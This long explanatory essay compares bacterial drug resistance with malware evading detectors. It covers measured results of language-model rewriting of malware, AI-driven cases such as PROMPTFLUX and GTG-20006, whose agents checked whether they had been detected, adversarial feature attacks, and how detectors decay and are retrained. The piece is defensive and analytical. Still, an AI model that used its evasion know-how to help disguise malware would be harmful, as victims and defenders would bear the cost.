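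Luria and Delbrück showed in 1943 that their bacteria became resistant before exposure to the virus. Similarly, hepatitis C patients who have never taken certain antiviral drugs already carry virus that resists them. Biologists also use the 1943 method to measure mutation rates. For example, if 37% of separate cultures contain no resistant cells, each culture had about one resistance mutation on average (because e⁻¹ is 0.37). Dividing that average by the number of cells per culture gives the rate. *Variation in RNA Virus Mutation Rates across Host Cells* (Combe and Sanjuán, 2014) reports a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per letter for an RNA virus in four kinds of mammalian cells, measured with such tests and sequencing.

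Rewriting that responds to a detection would look quite different in such a test. Imagine 20 separate rebuild loops that all start from the same program and face the same new detector on the same day. If their variants arose by blind change beforehand, a few loops might already hold hundreds of undetected versions, and most would hold none. If the loops change the program only after a detection, all 20 start with none. Suppose each loop then makes 100 attempts, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The loops would average 30 successes with a variance of 21, whereas in Luria and Delbrück's separate cultures the variance was far larger than the mean. (Loops that use the same language model might also share its blind spots, so they could all fail together.)

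Directed change therefore contradicts several predictions from biology. The number of infected computers matters much less than the number of attempts an attacker can make. Adaptation starts with a delay, since no resistant variant exists when the new detector arrives. The attacker also has to find out that a detection occurred before responding to it. The agents in the GTG-20006 case routinely checked whether they had been detected.

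Some viruses can partly direct their mutations. A virus that infects *Bordetella* bacteria concentrates mutations in the gene for the part that attaches to its host, where they are likely to be useful, but it doesn't control which mutations occur there. HIV doesn't seem able to target its mutations even this much. The outermost parts of its envelope protein vary more than any other part of the virus because the immune system keeps selecting new versions, yet Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap report about a third as many new mutations there as elsewhere.

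An example with invented numbers shows how much the viable fraction can matter:

- One million random changes × a viable fraction of one in a million = 1 working variant.
- 100 rewrites by a language model × a viable fraction of 0.8 = 80 working variants.

Ordinary machine code is estimated to tolerate random changes in a fraction of a percent of its length, which implies a higher survival rate than one in a million. If one random change in a thousand left the program working, a million changes would give 1,000 working variants, more than the language model's 80. But each would differ from the original in only one place, which would change the file's hash but probably not a learned detector's score. A language model can rewrite whole functions at once, so each of its variants can differ much more from the original.

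The number of working variants a detector would miss, which neither total measures, is the number of attempts multiplied by the viable fraction and by the share of working variants that the detector fails to flag. If that share were 5%, the detector would miss four of the 80 working variants.

### What researchers have measured

Results in this field go out of date quickly. In 2024, Unit 42 used language models to rewrite malicious JavaScript and found that many of the rewrites changed a classifier's verdict. The same year, Huang and colleagues made 400 variants of four kinds of malware with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now long outdated. The review *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) reports that they tested 160 variants on six antivirus products, with mixed results.

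Akil, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *LLMalMorph*. They took ten Windows malware programs with publicly available source code and used a language model to rewrite parts of each, which produced 618 variants. On VirusTotal, 449 of these (73%) were detected by a smaller share of antivirus products than the original.

The team then checked whether the variants with lower detection rates still worked. A variant passed if its sequence of requests to Windows matched at least 96% of the original's, in the same order. Between 20% and 86% passed, depending on the program, and the average across the ten programs was 52%. Very roughly, 38 of every 100 rewrites both lowered the detection rate and kept working. The invented viable fraction of 0.8 is near the top of the measured range.

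The viable fraction would have been lower without human help. When a rewritten program wouldn't compile, one of the researchers repaired it, which took 1.3 minutes per variant on average. An attacker in late 2026 could leave the repairs to a coding agent, as the operators of GTG-20006 apparently did, so the need for them is no longer much of an obstacle.

Many antivirus products still detect the rewritten malware. The share that detected the smallest program fell from 72% to an average of 41%, and for a program that steals payment card data it fell from 83% to 72%. For one ransomware variant, it fell to 29%. Rewriting can even raise the detection rate. On a second scanning service, some variants of the smallest program had a detection rate of 41%, compared with 27% for the original.

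Akil and colleagues also tested variants against three learned detectors, each with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Two of the detectors flagged none of the ten original programs, so there was nothing to evade. The third flagged four, and the team tested six styles of rewriting on each. In 15 of these 24 combinations, no variant evaded the detector. The highest success rate in any combination was 91%, which probably comes from a small group of variants, since 10 successes out of 11 would give that figure.

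Malguise, a tool that searches for changes to the finished program without using a language model, did about as well. It got three of the same four programs past the same detector with one variant each, so language models aren't necessary for this kind of evasion. However, Malguise was built to beat learned detectors, while the language model's rewrites weren't aimed at any particular detector.

Tran, Dahle and colleagues found a much larger effect on Android malware in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026). Their classifier assigns an app to a malware family based on which functions call which others and what each function's code does. One version was right about 95% of the time on ordinary test apps, but only 34% of the time on 100 apps that it hadn't seen in training and whose functions a small language model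 had rewritten. Adding code rewritten by a different language model to the training data raised this to 44% at best.

That is a serious loss of accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily mean the variants evaded detection, because an app assigned to the wrong malware family may still be flagged as malware. Tran and colleagues also never ran the rewritten code, so it is unknown how many variants worked, and some of the misclassified ones may have been broken.

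Neither study measures how many rewrites still work and also evade an up-to-date commercial product that watches behaviour, which is what an attacker would most want to know. Akil and colleagues measured viable fractions far higher than the estimate for random changes to machine code, but these fractions vary so much between programs that an average is a poor guide to any particular piece of malware. Both studies used small models, with 22 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and stronger models would probably break fewer programs.

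### Borrowed genes and shared code

A bacterium can pick up a resistance gene from another cell, sometimes one of a different species, through horizontal gene transfer rather than relying on its own mutations. That gene has already survived selection elsewhere, so it is far more likely to help than a random mutation.

Attackers get the same benefit from shared code. The ten programs that Akil and colleagues rewrote included parts of Conti and Babuk, two well-known families of ransomware, and anyone else could start from the same public code. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group also found a maturing underground market for AI tools, including some for writing or improving malware. Sellers offered free versions with advertising and charged a subscription for more features. One skilled author's solution can therefore reach many attackers who could not have written it themselves.

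Unplanned mixing of code can produce something new. A virus called Pinfi sometimes infected computer worms, and Iliopoulos and colleagues note that security products didn't always recognise the infected worms. Biological viruses also swap genetic material, which can bring two helpful mutations together or separate a helpful mutation from harmful ones. But Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap describe a variant of Sindbis virus that mutated and recombined more than usual, had low fitness and tended to accumulate defective copies.

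An attacker can choose which code to borrow and test the result, so a larger fraction of variants should work than when biological viruses mix their genes at random. But sharing also helps defenders, because a popular tool gives them many samples to learn from. If everything the tool produces has some feature in common, a detector that learns that feature can catch malware from all of the tool's users.

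### Cutting off the generator

Malware that relies on a language model has to get its variants from an outside supplier, which can refuse to provide them, whereas bacteria have their own machinery for making mutations.

PROMPTFLUX's code contained the key for its Gemini account, and the hourly version prompted the model to keep that key in every rewrite, so all its descendants would depend on the same account. Revoking the key would stop the rewriting in every copy at once. Existing copies could keep running, but they would no longer change, and defenders could then write signatures to detect them.

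Providers can also ban the people who build malware on their own machines. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code, and 67% to develop malware. The study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so these aren't the shares among all attackers. A ban comes after at least some of the work is done, and the attacker may open another account or switch to another company's model. Anthropic has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block some requests as they arrive, such as those for help with ransomware.

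Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken this control. Akil and colleagues ran theirs on a server with one graphics card. An attacker who does the same needs no account, and no provider can see the requests or cut off access.

Open weights help attackers less if the model runs on somebody else's computer. PROMPTSTEAL reached its open model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, probably with stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could cancel those tokens, just as Google could revoke a Gemini key. Including the model with the malware isn't very practical either. The one Akil and colleagues used takes up 12 gigabytes, which would be hard to hide in a file disguised as an invoice. QUIETVAULT avoided this problem by using AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, but this works only if the victim has them.

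A rebuild loop has none of these difficulties, because its model can run on the attacker's own hardware and only the finished malware has to reach the target. The operators of GTG-20006 nevertheless used Claude, and Anthropic discovered and disrupted their operation. The operators may have thought a stronger model was worth that risk.

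## Which changes escape detection and what they cost

A variant helps an attacker only if detectors miss it, and a change that hides a program may also damage it. Similarly, a mutation that protects a bacterium from a drug can disrupt something else the cell needs. Biologists study such trade-offs with fitness landscapes, in which height represents fitness and versions one mutation apart are neighbours. A version that is fitter than all its neighbours is a peak. A population moving between peaks by single mutations has to cross a valley of less fit versions, and selection works against the descent.

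### Five mutations in 120 orders

Many bacteria resist penicillin and related drugs with an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Five mutations in or next to the gene for one such enzyme together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold, and a population could acquire them one at a time in 120 different orders. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, built all 32 combinations of the five and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop *E. coli* carrying each one from growing. Every mutation raised resistance in only 18 of the 120 orders, and they counted only those 18 as accessible to selection.

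The other 102 orders fail because of epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. With the original enzyme, 0.088 micrograms of cefotaxime per millilitre stopped the bacteria. The mutation G238S raised that to 1.4. Another, M182T, made no measurable difference by itself, but raised the figure to 32 when added to G238S. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying the drug but also less stable and more likely to clump, and M182T makes it more stable. The extra stability helps little until G238S is present, so no order that begins with M182T is accessible. Four of the five mutations fail to help in some combinations.

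Populations wouldn't follow the 18 accessible orders equally often, either. Weinreich and colleagues tried two models. In one, half of all populations would follow just four orders, and in the other, just two. But no population would get stuck, because this landscape has only one peak, so every lower version has at least one mutation that helps. *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* simulated the evolution of resistance in a malaria parasite, where the landscape is rougher, and found three possible end points. About 7% of the simulated populations stopped at the fifth-best version.

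The count of 18 is also strict because it excludes borrowed genes and any mutation beyond the five. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports that routes with more steps than the minimum make adaptation easier. Epistasis blocks most routes, but *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways* (Franke, Klözer and colleagues, 2011) found a substantial probability that at least one of the shortest routes to the top of a model landscape is accessible.

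### What resistance costs bacteria

Antibiotic resistance may leave a bacterium worse off when the drug is absent. To measure this disadvantage, researchers grow a resistant strain together with its sensitive ancestor, without the drug, and see which one takes over. A relative fitness of 1 means they compete equally well. Melnyk, Wong and Kassen (2014), in *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations*, pooled such experiments on 179 single mutations in eight species and found a mean fitness of 0.88, although some mutations reduced fitness little or not at all.

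A cost of this size matters a great deal over time. If the two strains start out equally common and the resistant one has relative fitness *w*, the sensitive strain outnumbers it a thousand to one after

*t* = log₂(1,000) ÷ (1 − *w*) generations.

For *w* = 0.88 that is about 83 generations. Vanacker, Lenuzza and Rasigade (2023), in *The fitness cost of horizontally transferred and mutational antimicrobial resistance*, calculate that if *E. coli* cells double every 20 minutes, resistant cells with a fitness of 0.9 virtually disappear in about 33 hours, and those with a fitness of 0.99 in two weeks.

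Borrowed resistance is cheaper than home-grown resistance. Vogwill and MacLean (2014), in *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance*, found a mean fitness of 0.79 for resistance through mutation and 0.91 for resistance carried on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can pass between bacteria. A later collection of 220 records in *Ecology-based approach to predict no-effect antibiotic concentrations* has the same pattern. In *E. coli*, Vanacker and colleagues estimate that each additional mutated gene lowers fitness by 3.7% and each additional borrowed gene by only 1.1%. Mutations typically alter an enzyme that the cell needs, whereas a borrowed gene typically brings a new one. (These averages may be somewhat too high. Vanacker and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the studies they pooled. Melnyk and colleagues saw a similar lopsidedness in theirs but thought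 it was real, because a resistance mutation without a cost would have been the more publishable finding.)

Bacteria can also regain the fitness they lose by becoming resistant. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* (MacLean and Vogwill, 2014) describes a classic experiment in which researchers grew streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* without the drug. The bacteria acquired compensatory mutations, which restore fitness and leave the resistance in place, although the researchers had expected the resistance to disappear. This can happen quickly. In *Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes*, most of the mutants with reduced fitness had recovered fully or partly after 100 generations, in that case with the antibiotic still present.

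In patients, unlike in laboratory cultures, resistance usually declines after treatment stops. In one study of children who had taken amoxicillin, it returned to its earlier level within 12 weeks. MacLean and Vogwill argue that a few sensitive bacteria survive most treatments and outcompete the resistant ones before these can compensate. Laboratory experiments don't show this because they start from a single resistant clone. *Simulating the host niche* still treats compensation as the main reason that resistance persists when it reduces fitness, but its leading examples are the tuberculosis bacterium and *P. aeruginosa*, which both cause long infections. MacLean and Vogwill exempt such infections from their argument because months of treatment may kill every sensitive competitor. Even among drug-resistant tuberculosis samples worldwide, only about 30% showed compensation.

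Compensation carries over easily to malware, because a programmer or coding agent that finds a rewritten function broken can repair it and keep the disguise. Borrowed resistance, which does less harm to its host, also has a parallel in packers, which wrap the working code instead of altering it as a rewrite does.

Competition carries over less well from bacteria to malware. When resistance slows bacterial growth, sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones and resistance disappears from the population. Disguised malware rarely has to compete with undisguised malware for the same computer, so nothing would drive the disguises out if a company switched off its detector. Attackers might drop a disguise that had become a nuisance, but they could keep a copy and bring it back when the detector returned.

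### Changing the numbers and changing the program

A simple way to give malware a height on a landscape is

fitness = (share of its task that the program completes) × (chance that the detector misses it).

Suppose a program completes its whole task and has a 20% chance of going undetected, which gives it a fitness of 0.2. A disguise that raises the chance to 60% but ruins half of the task increases fitness to 0.3. If the disguise ruins three quarters of the task instead, fitness falls to 0.15.

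Image classifiers are easier to fool than malware detectors because an altered picture doesn't have to run. An attacker can change any pixel to another colour and still have a valid picture. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that a single altered byte can crash a program, and that one altered instruction can make it read a file instead of writing one.

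Researchers therefore add a formal condition. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, assume an oracle, an imaginary judge that takes two files and answers whether they have the same functionality. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, write the condition as an equation. If *z* is the original program, *z*′ the altered one and Sem the behaviour of a program, then

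Sem(*z*′) = Sem(*z*).

No procedure can check this equation for every pair of programs. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) replace it with a set of tests and call two programs equivalent if they give the same results on every test. They add that the altered program should look plausible to a human analyst, and that the changes should survive routine clean-up, such as removing code that never runs.

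A learned detector sees only the numbers, or features, computed from a program. On paper, an attacker could look for a small change to the numbers that makes the detector's verdict harmless. But there may be no working program with those numbers. If *x* is the original list of numbers and *δ* the change the attacker wants, a real program generally ends up at

*x* + *δ* + *η*,

where *η* stands for side effects, the further changes that come with keeping the program valid. Say the original scores 0.9, the detector raises an alarm at 0.5, and *δ* would lower the score to 0.4. If the side effects add 0.2, the real program scores 0.6 and the detector catches it. Side effects can also help the attacker by chance. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful change to the numbers must exist before a successful program can, but that its existence doesn't guarantee one.

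Side effects can be large. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Pierazzi and colleagues' method for Android apps. Against one detector, the method counted an average of 5 changed features per app, but the finished apps differed from the originals in an average of 20.7.

Features also differ in how easily an attacker can change them. Rosenberg and colleagues note that adding text to a file is much easier than adding requests to the operating system. This fits the distinction between cryptic and functional variation, since ransomware can freely change its appearance but must still encrypt files. It also fits Unit 42's finding that AI hasn't changed how malware runs.

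Behavioural detectors still rely on features, which researchers also attack. *Tarallo* (2025) studies detectors that classify a program by its sequence of requests to the operating system. The attacker has the same difficulty there, because not every sequence belongs to a program that can run. The defender has a difficulty too, because backup software, like ransomware, reads large numbers of documents and writes scrambled copies of them. A rule against this behaviour would catch the ransomware but also cause false alarms.

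### Broken, slow or conspicuous

Early research probably made evasion look easier than it was. Pierazzi and colleagues reported that every altered app their tool managed to build got past the detector, usually after less than 100 seconds of work. They checked the apps by installing and running them, which shows that an app starts but not that it still does what it did before.

Scano and colleagues used a stricter test, running original and altered apps on a real phone and comparing the requests each one made to the phone. As published, the 2019 tool built only four of 100 apps against one detector, and none of the four ran. The table includes a repaired version of the tool.

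| Method | Passed the installation test | Ran without crashing | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| A method from 2023 | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| A method from 2020 | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The paper's text gives 38 for the repaired method, but its table gives 32. The 2020 method passes every installation test but preserves behaviour in only 16% of cases. The 2023 method's apparent success rate against one detector falls from 84% to an estimated 48% after a correction for apps that no longer behaved as they should.

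The top row shows a bad result for defenders. Scano and colleagues attribute two of their four failures to a tool that broke the same apps even without alterations, and the other two to gaps in the monitoring. Their altered apps also roughly halved the number of detections by commercial products on VirusTotal. On Windows, *PhantomCall* (2026) reports that 147 of 1,706 altered programs, or 8.6%, failed a test of preserved behaviour. Both rates are far better than the 52% average for the language-model rewrites of Windows malware in LLMalMorph, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Careful engineering seems able to prevent most of this loss of function, unlike the harm from a mutation in an enzyme that a cell can't do without.

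These tests may still miss some damage, because each app ran for four minutes and the path a program takes through its code can depend on what is on the victim's machine. Even if an attacker tests thoroughly before release, the malware could still fail on some victims' machines because of faults that never appeared in testing.

Evading detection can also slow malware down. A packed program has to unpack itself at launch, and one that queries a language model has to wait for the answer. The delay matters most when malware slows its main task to look like ordinary use. Ransomware that runs at a tenth of its full speed needs 100 minutes for a ten-minute job, which gives a detector or an alert employee 90 more minutes to catch it.

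Some disguises attract attention. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided packing or scrambling programs because, they note, antivirus companies often flag programs for that alone. But in the retest, their own method made apps 24% larger on average and altered more than 900 components in each, compared with 0.17% and fewer than nine for the newer method. LONGSTREAM's 32 checks for daylight saving time were also conspicuous.

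Defenders can also design a detector so that certain disguises never work. In a monotonic classifier, adding features can only raise the suspicion score, so padding a program with harmless code gains nothing. However, according to Pierazzi and colleagues, earlier work on Windows malware found that such classifiers raised many false alarms and lowered the detection rate by an average of 13%.

Finally, what hides a program from one detector may not hide it from the next. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, found that programs altered to evade one detector were generally less effective against others. Each detector has its own landscape, in other words, and a peak on one may be a slope on another. (In bacteria the effect can be stronger still: with collateral sensitivity, resistance to one drug makes a cell more vulnerable to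 a second.)

### Crossing valleys with a plan

If a program stores its settings in a file, changing only the file's format or only the code that reads it breaks the program, but changing both together works. This is the kind of fitness valley that stops bacteria, though any competent programmer crosses it easily by making both changes at once.

Bacteria rarely acquire two particular mutations at once. In a population of *E. coli* that produces a billion new cells per generation, a particular one-letter mutation would arise about once in eleven generations, but two would arise together in the same cell only about once in 130 billion. Real populations can acquire both sooner, especially if they are large, because a cell with the first mutation may survive long enough to acquire the second.

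Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, used the data on the five cefotaxime mutations to calculate what double changes would open up.

| Steps allowed | Possible routes | Accessible routes |
|---|---|---|
| Five single changes | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| One double change and three single ones | 240 | 76 (32%) |
| Two double changes and one single one | 90 | 53 (59%) |

Allowing steps that neither raise nor lower resistance also opened 78 of the 120 single-step orders. Double changes make the route harder to predict. If all helpful steps are equally likely, two independent populations take the same route 7.8% of the time with single changes only, and 1.3% of the time if double changes are as common as single ones. A defender would find it harder to guess the next variant if the attacker makes several changes at once.

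These numbers are only suggestive, because Roy was studying mutation, not planning. In one way they understate a planner's advantage. A planner could make all five changes in a single step, so their order would no longer matter. Broken intermediate versions would not matter either, because the attacker can keep them on their own computer until the work is finished, whereas every intermediate bacterium has to survive in the patient.

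But a planner needs to know which combination of changes to aim for. Five possible changes give only 32 combinations to try, while 50 give about 10¹⁵. The National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) describes how this problem affects protein engineers, who do plan their changes. Improving a protein one helpful mutation at a time can fail, because the next helpful mutation may become available only after several neutral or harmful ones.

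Malware authors have the program, often with its source code, and can see which changes must be made together to keep it working. Li and colleagues conclude that practical evasion depends largely on how much freedom the attacker has to alter the program, and a language model that can rewrite whole functions has a great deal. But attackers usually see the detector only through the verdicts they manage to collect. An attacker that plans ahead should therefore easily combine changes that would break the program if made separately, but may have to search almost blindly when the detector flags every working version it tries.

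Planning also can't find an evasive version of a program if none exists. If every program that encrypts a user's documents without permission triggers the detector, no combination of changes to the code will help, and the attacker has to give up the task or find another way to make money. Real behavioural detectors miss some of these programs, but defenders can update them while the attacker searches. In experiments by Jurečková and colleagues, repeated retraining meant that successful evasion took up to about a hundred times as much effort.

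### What Cohen's theorem rules out

In 1984 the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that contains the detector and runs it on the program's own code. The program would do nothing if the detector called it a virus and spread if the detector called it harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

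This result applies only to a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm, on any program that anyone could write. It doesn't prove that attackers must win, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Either requirement alone is trivial to meet, by flagging every program or by flagging none. Commercial products accept some errors of both kinds. They can also treat a program as unknown and block it or run it in a sandbox, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often a detector fails on the malware that people actually write, or how much work an attacker needs to find a failure.

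Attackers face the same kind of limit. They can restrict themselves to changes that preserve a program's behaviour by design. But if they let a language model rewrite the code freely, no general procedure can determine whether the new version still does everything the old one did, so they have to rely on tests, as the makers of detectors do.

The program in Cohen's proof also defeats only the detector inside it. A second detector could recognise that program by its hash. Somebody could then write a new program around the second detector, which a third detector could recognise, and this could continue without end. The outcome at any moment depends on which is newer, the latest detector or the latest program.

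## How learned detectors age and are renewed

A learned detector starts to fall behind before anyone installs it, because attackers keep producing new files while its makers collect and label examples, train the model, set the threshold and distribute the result. The detector then stays the same until the next update, which may come late, or never if malware blocks it, as GTG-20006's malware did.

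### Finding and labelling examples

A detector can be trained only on files that have already been found. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) note that a sample can reach VirusTotal within hours of appearing on a monitored device, but that other antivirus companies have sometimes seen a sample 100 days before it reached VirusTotal. Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, also know of samples that existed for months or years without entering any such service. Researchers can't easily tell from a file when it first appeared, because many Windows programs, malicious or harmless, carry an unreliable compilation date. When Raff and Kapoor trained models to estimate when a file first appeared, the errors spanned a substantial part of EMBER2024's 64-week collection period.

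Labelling takes longer still. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting the antivirus verdicts used to label EMBER2024. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research showing that such verdicts take about a year to stabilise. A company can label files sooner if it accepts more mistakes.

The labels also depend on how many antivirus products must agree. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about a million Android apps, labels an app malicious if at least four products flag it. If the threshold were ten, 58% of its malicious apps would lose the label.

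Analysts can label only a small part of the new malware by hand. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day, and *SEED* (2026) gives the same number for a single analyst. Tupadha and Stamp (2021), in *Machine Learning for Malware Evolution Detection*, quote an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. At 80 files each, labeling them all would take 7,000 analysts.

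A model can learn the wrong thing from its examples even when more computers speed up its training. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a model on the raw bytes of Windows files, excluding all harmless software built with one common set of Microsoft tools. The model flagged 29.9% of the excluded software, compared with 0.09% of harmless software built with tools represented in its training data. It had apparently learned to recognise the tools, which are a poor guide to whether a program is malicious. A model that used measures of file structure performed much better.

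### Why defenders can't just lower the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold can help it catch new malware, but it also flags more harmless files. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), engineers usually run the detector on harmless files kept out of training and set the threshold to give a false-positive rate they can accept. Even a very low rate can produce many false alarms, because most files are harmless.

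Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones a day. A detector that catches 99% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

The table shows how this might change with the threshold. The detection rates are invented, but any detector involves some trade-off of this kind.

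| Threshold | False-positive rate | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| As above | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Lower | 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one catches one more malicious file and adds 9,000 false alarms. If an analyst can check 80 alarms a day, the company needs 14 analysts for the middle row and 127 for the bottom one. It would hire far fewer than 127, and the analysts would start to ignore alarms, including real ones.

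Pendlebury and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by changing the share of malware in a detector's training data, which has much the same effect as moving the threshold. Raising the share from 10% to 50% cut missed malicious apps from 3,851 to 1,793 but increased false alarms from 965 to 3,728.

The problem is milder where malware is common. If 100,000 of a million files were malicious, the detector in the middle row would raise 99,000 true alarms and 900 false ones. Pendlebury and colleagues report estimates that 6% to 19% of Android apps are malicious, and that in some studies of desktop computers most software downloads are malware. But a test set in which half the files are malicious can make a detector look much more usable than it would be on an office network. Joyce and colleagues' standard detector caught 94.48% of the malware in such a test, with a false-positive rate of 1%.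 On the company's files, it would raise 94 true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

### How fast detectors decay

Concept drift is change over time in the data a model classifies, which makes its learned rule less accurate. Both malware and harmless software change. Harmless software changes, for example, when developers adopt new tools.

Harang and Ducau, data scientists at the security company Sophos, tried to measure the speed of this change in a 2018 talk, *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*. They trained a model on one month of files from 2017, ran it on the following months, and repeated this for other starting months. They counted the files on which the model was unsure, which suggests it had seen nothing like them, and the files on which it was very confident. They estimated that each quarter about 1% of established samples gave way to novel ones and about 4% of the most recognisable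 samples disappeared. At 4% a quarter, about 15% of the most recognisable samples would be gone after a year.

By this measure malware was changing slowly, and old samples disappeared faster than new kinds arrived. The model could also recognise some kinds of malware before it had trained on any examples of them. It was highly confident about 56% of WannaCry samples before any had entered its training data, and it detected 99.98% of those high-confidence samples. WannaCry was the ransomware that spread worldwide in May 2017. Harang and Ducau warned that their estimates had large error bars. They also thought that techniques for evading machine learning were not yet well developed, so malware authors may have been under little selection pressure to make changes that would show up in the model's output.

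In the same year, Pendlebury and colleagues showed that many researchers had been testing detectors in a way that hid their decay. A common method shuffles files from several years and trains on a random part of them, so the detector gets to study malware from the future. The paper set three rules, which later work such as *DRMD* (2025) also follows:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
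- The harmless and malicious test files must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test must be realistic.

The team applied these rules to 129,728 Android apps, 10% of them malicious, and compared detectors by their F1 score. This combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of malware that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

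A perfect detector scores 1. The detector with 99 true alarms and 1,000 false ones scores about 0.17, despite its 99% recall. Under shuffled testing, two well-known Android detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, scored 0.91 and 0.83. When the team trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, they averaged 0.58 and 0.32. The third rule mattered as much as the other two. Even with the dates in the right order, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 when 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware.

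Even a test that follows the rules can mislead if its dates happen to fall in a quiet period. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls this a lucky split and recommends repeating the test with several starting dates. It also warns that the 10% estimate for Android malware may be out of date.

Haque and colleagues tracked the decay for longer, using four standard models that were trained on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

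| Test period | Malware missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false-positive rate fell as the detector got worse, and Haque and colleagues think it stayed low because harmless apps change less than malware. A company that monitored only false positives would have seen nothing wrong. The detector's performance didn't decline steadily, since F1 scores recovered between 2019 and 2022 and then dropped sharply from 2023 to 2024. On an older collection of Android apps, the same kind of model missed 22% of malware at first and 48% a year later, and then stopped getting worse.

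Windows detectors seem to decay more slowly, at least over shorter periods. In Joyce and colleagues' test, the detector caught 94.48% of the malware in files up to 12 weeks newer than its training data. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested a similar detector on four successive groups of files from June 2023 to December 2024, and the detector's F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.905. Neither result shows what would happen after ten years without an update, though few companies would wait that long.

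An average over all malware also hides where a detector fails. Joyce and colleagues concluded that their detector worked well on new versions of known families but less well on new families. It did worse still on files that every antivirus product had initially missed. It scored 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the missed files, where 1 is perfect. This score tends to rise when malware makes up more of the test, and malware was more common in the test with the missed files, so the lower score there means those files were harder to detect.

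These studies mostly show how detectors perform as the overall mix of software changes. None measures how well a detector performs against someone rewriting malware to evade it. A rebuild loop could make one attacker's malware undetectable within days without visibly changing the detector's average performance.

### Retraining with few labels

Retraining restores much of the lost accuracy, and most of the benefit comes from a small share of the labels. Pendlebury and colleagues updated their two detectors every month for two years. In one version they used the correct label of every new app. In others they used active learning, labelling only the apps about which the detector was least certain. The table also shows how long the labelling would take at 80 apps a day.

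| Apps labelled over two years | Days of labelling | DREBIN's average F1 | MaMaDroid's average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling every sample from the two years would take more than two years, but labelling a tenth of them gives nearly the same result. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) also found that 10% of the labels came close to full labelling, on both Android and Windows. In practice, though, defenders face far more samples than a research collection contains. Labelling just 1% of 560,000 samples a day would still take 70 analysts.

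A detector can also set aside files it classifies with low confidence for a person to inspect. This raised DREBIN's average F1 to 0.72 but put 10,283 apps in quarantine. MaMaDroid performed slightly worse with this approach, apparently because its confidence scores did not reliably predict its mistakes.

*ADAPT* (2025) avoids the wait for labels by retraining a detector on its own predictions. This can work when software changes gradually, because the detector still classifies most files correctly and can adjust in small steps. It is riskier with malware built to evade that detector. If the detector confidently classifies a new variant as harmless, the next version of the detector will be trained on that wrong label.

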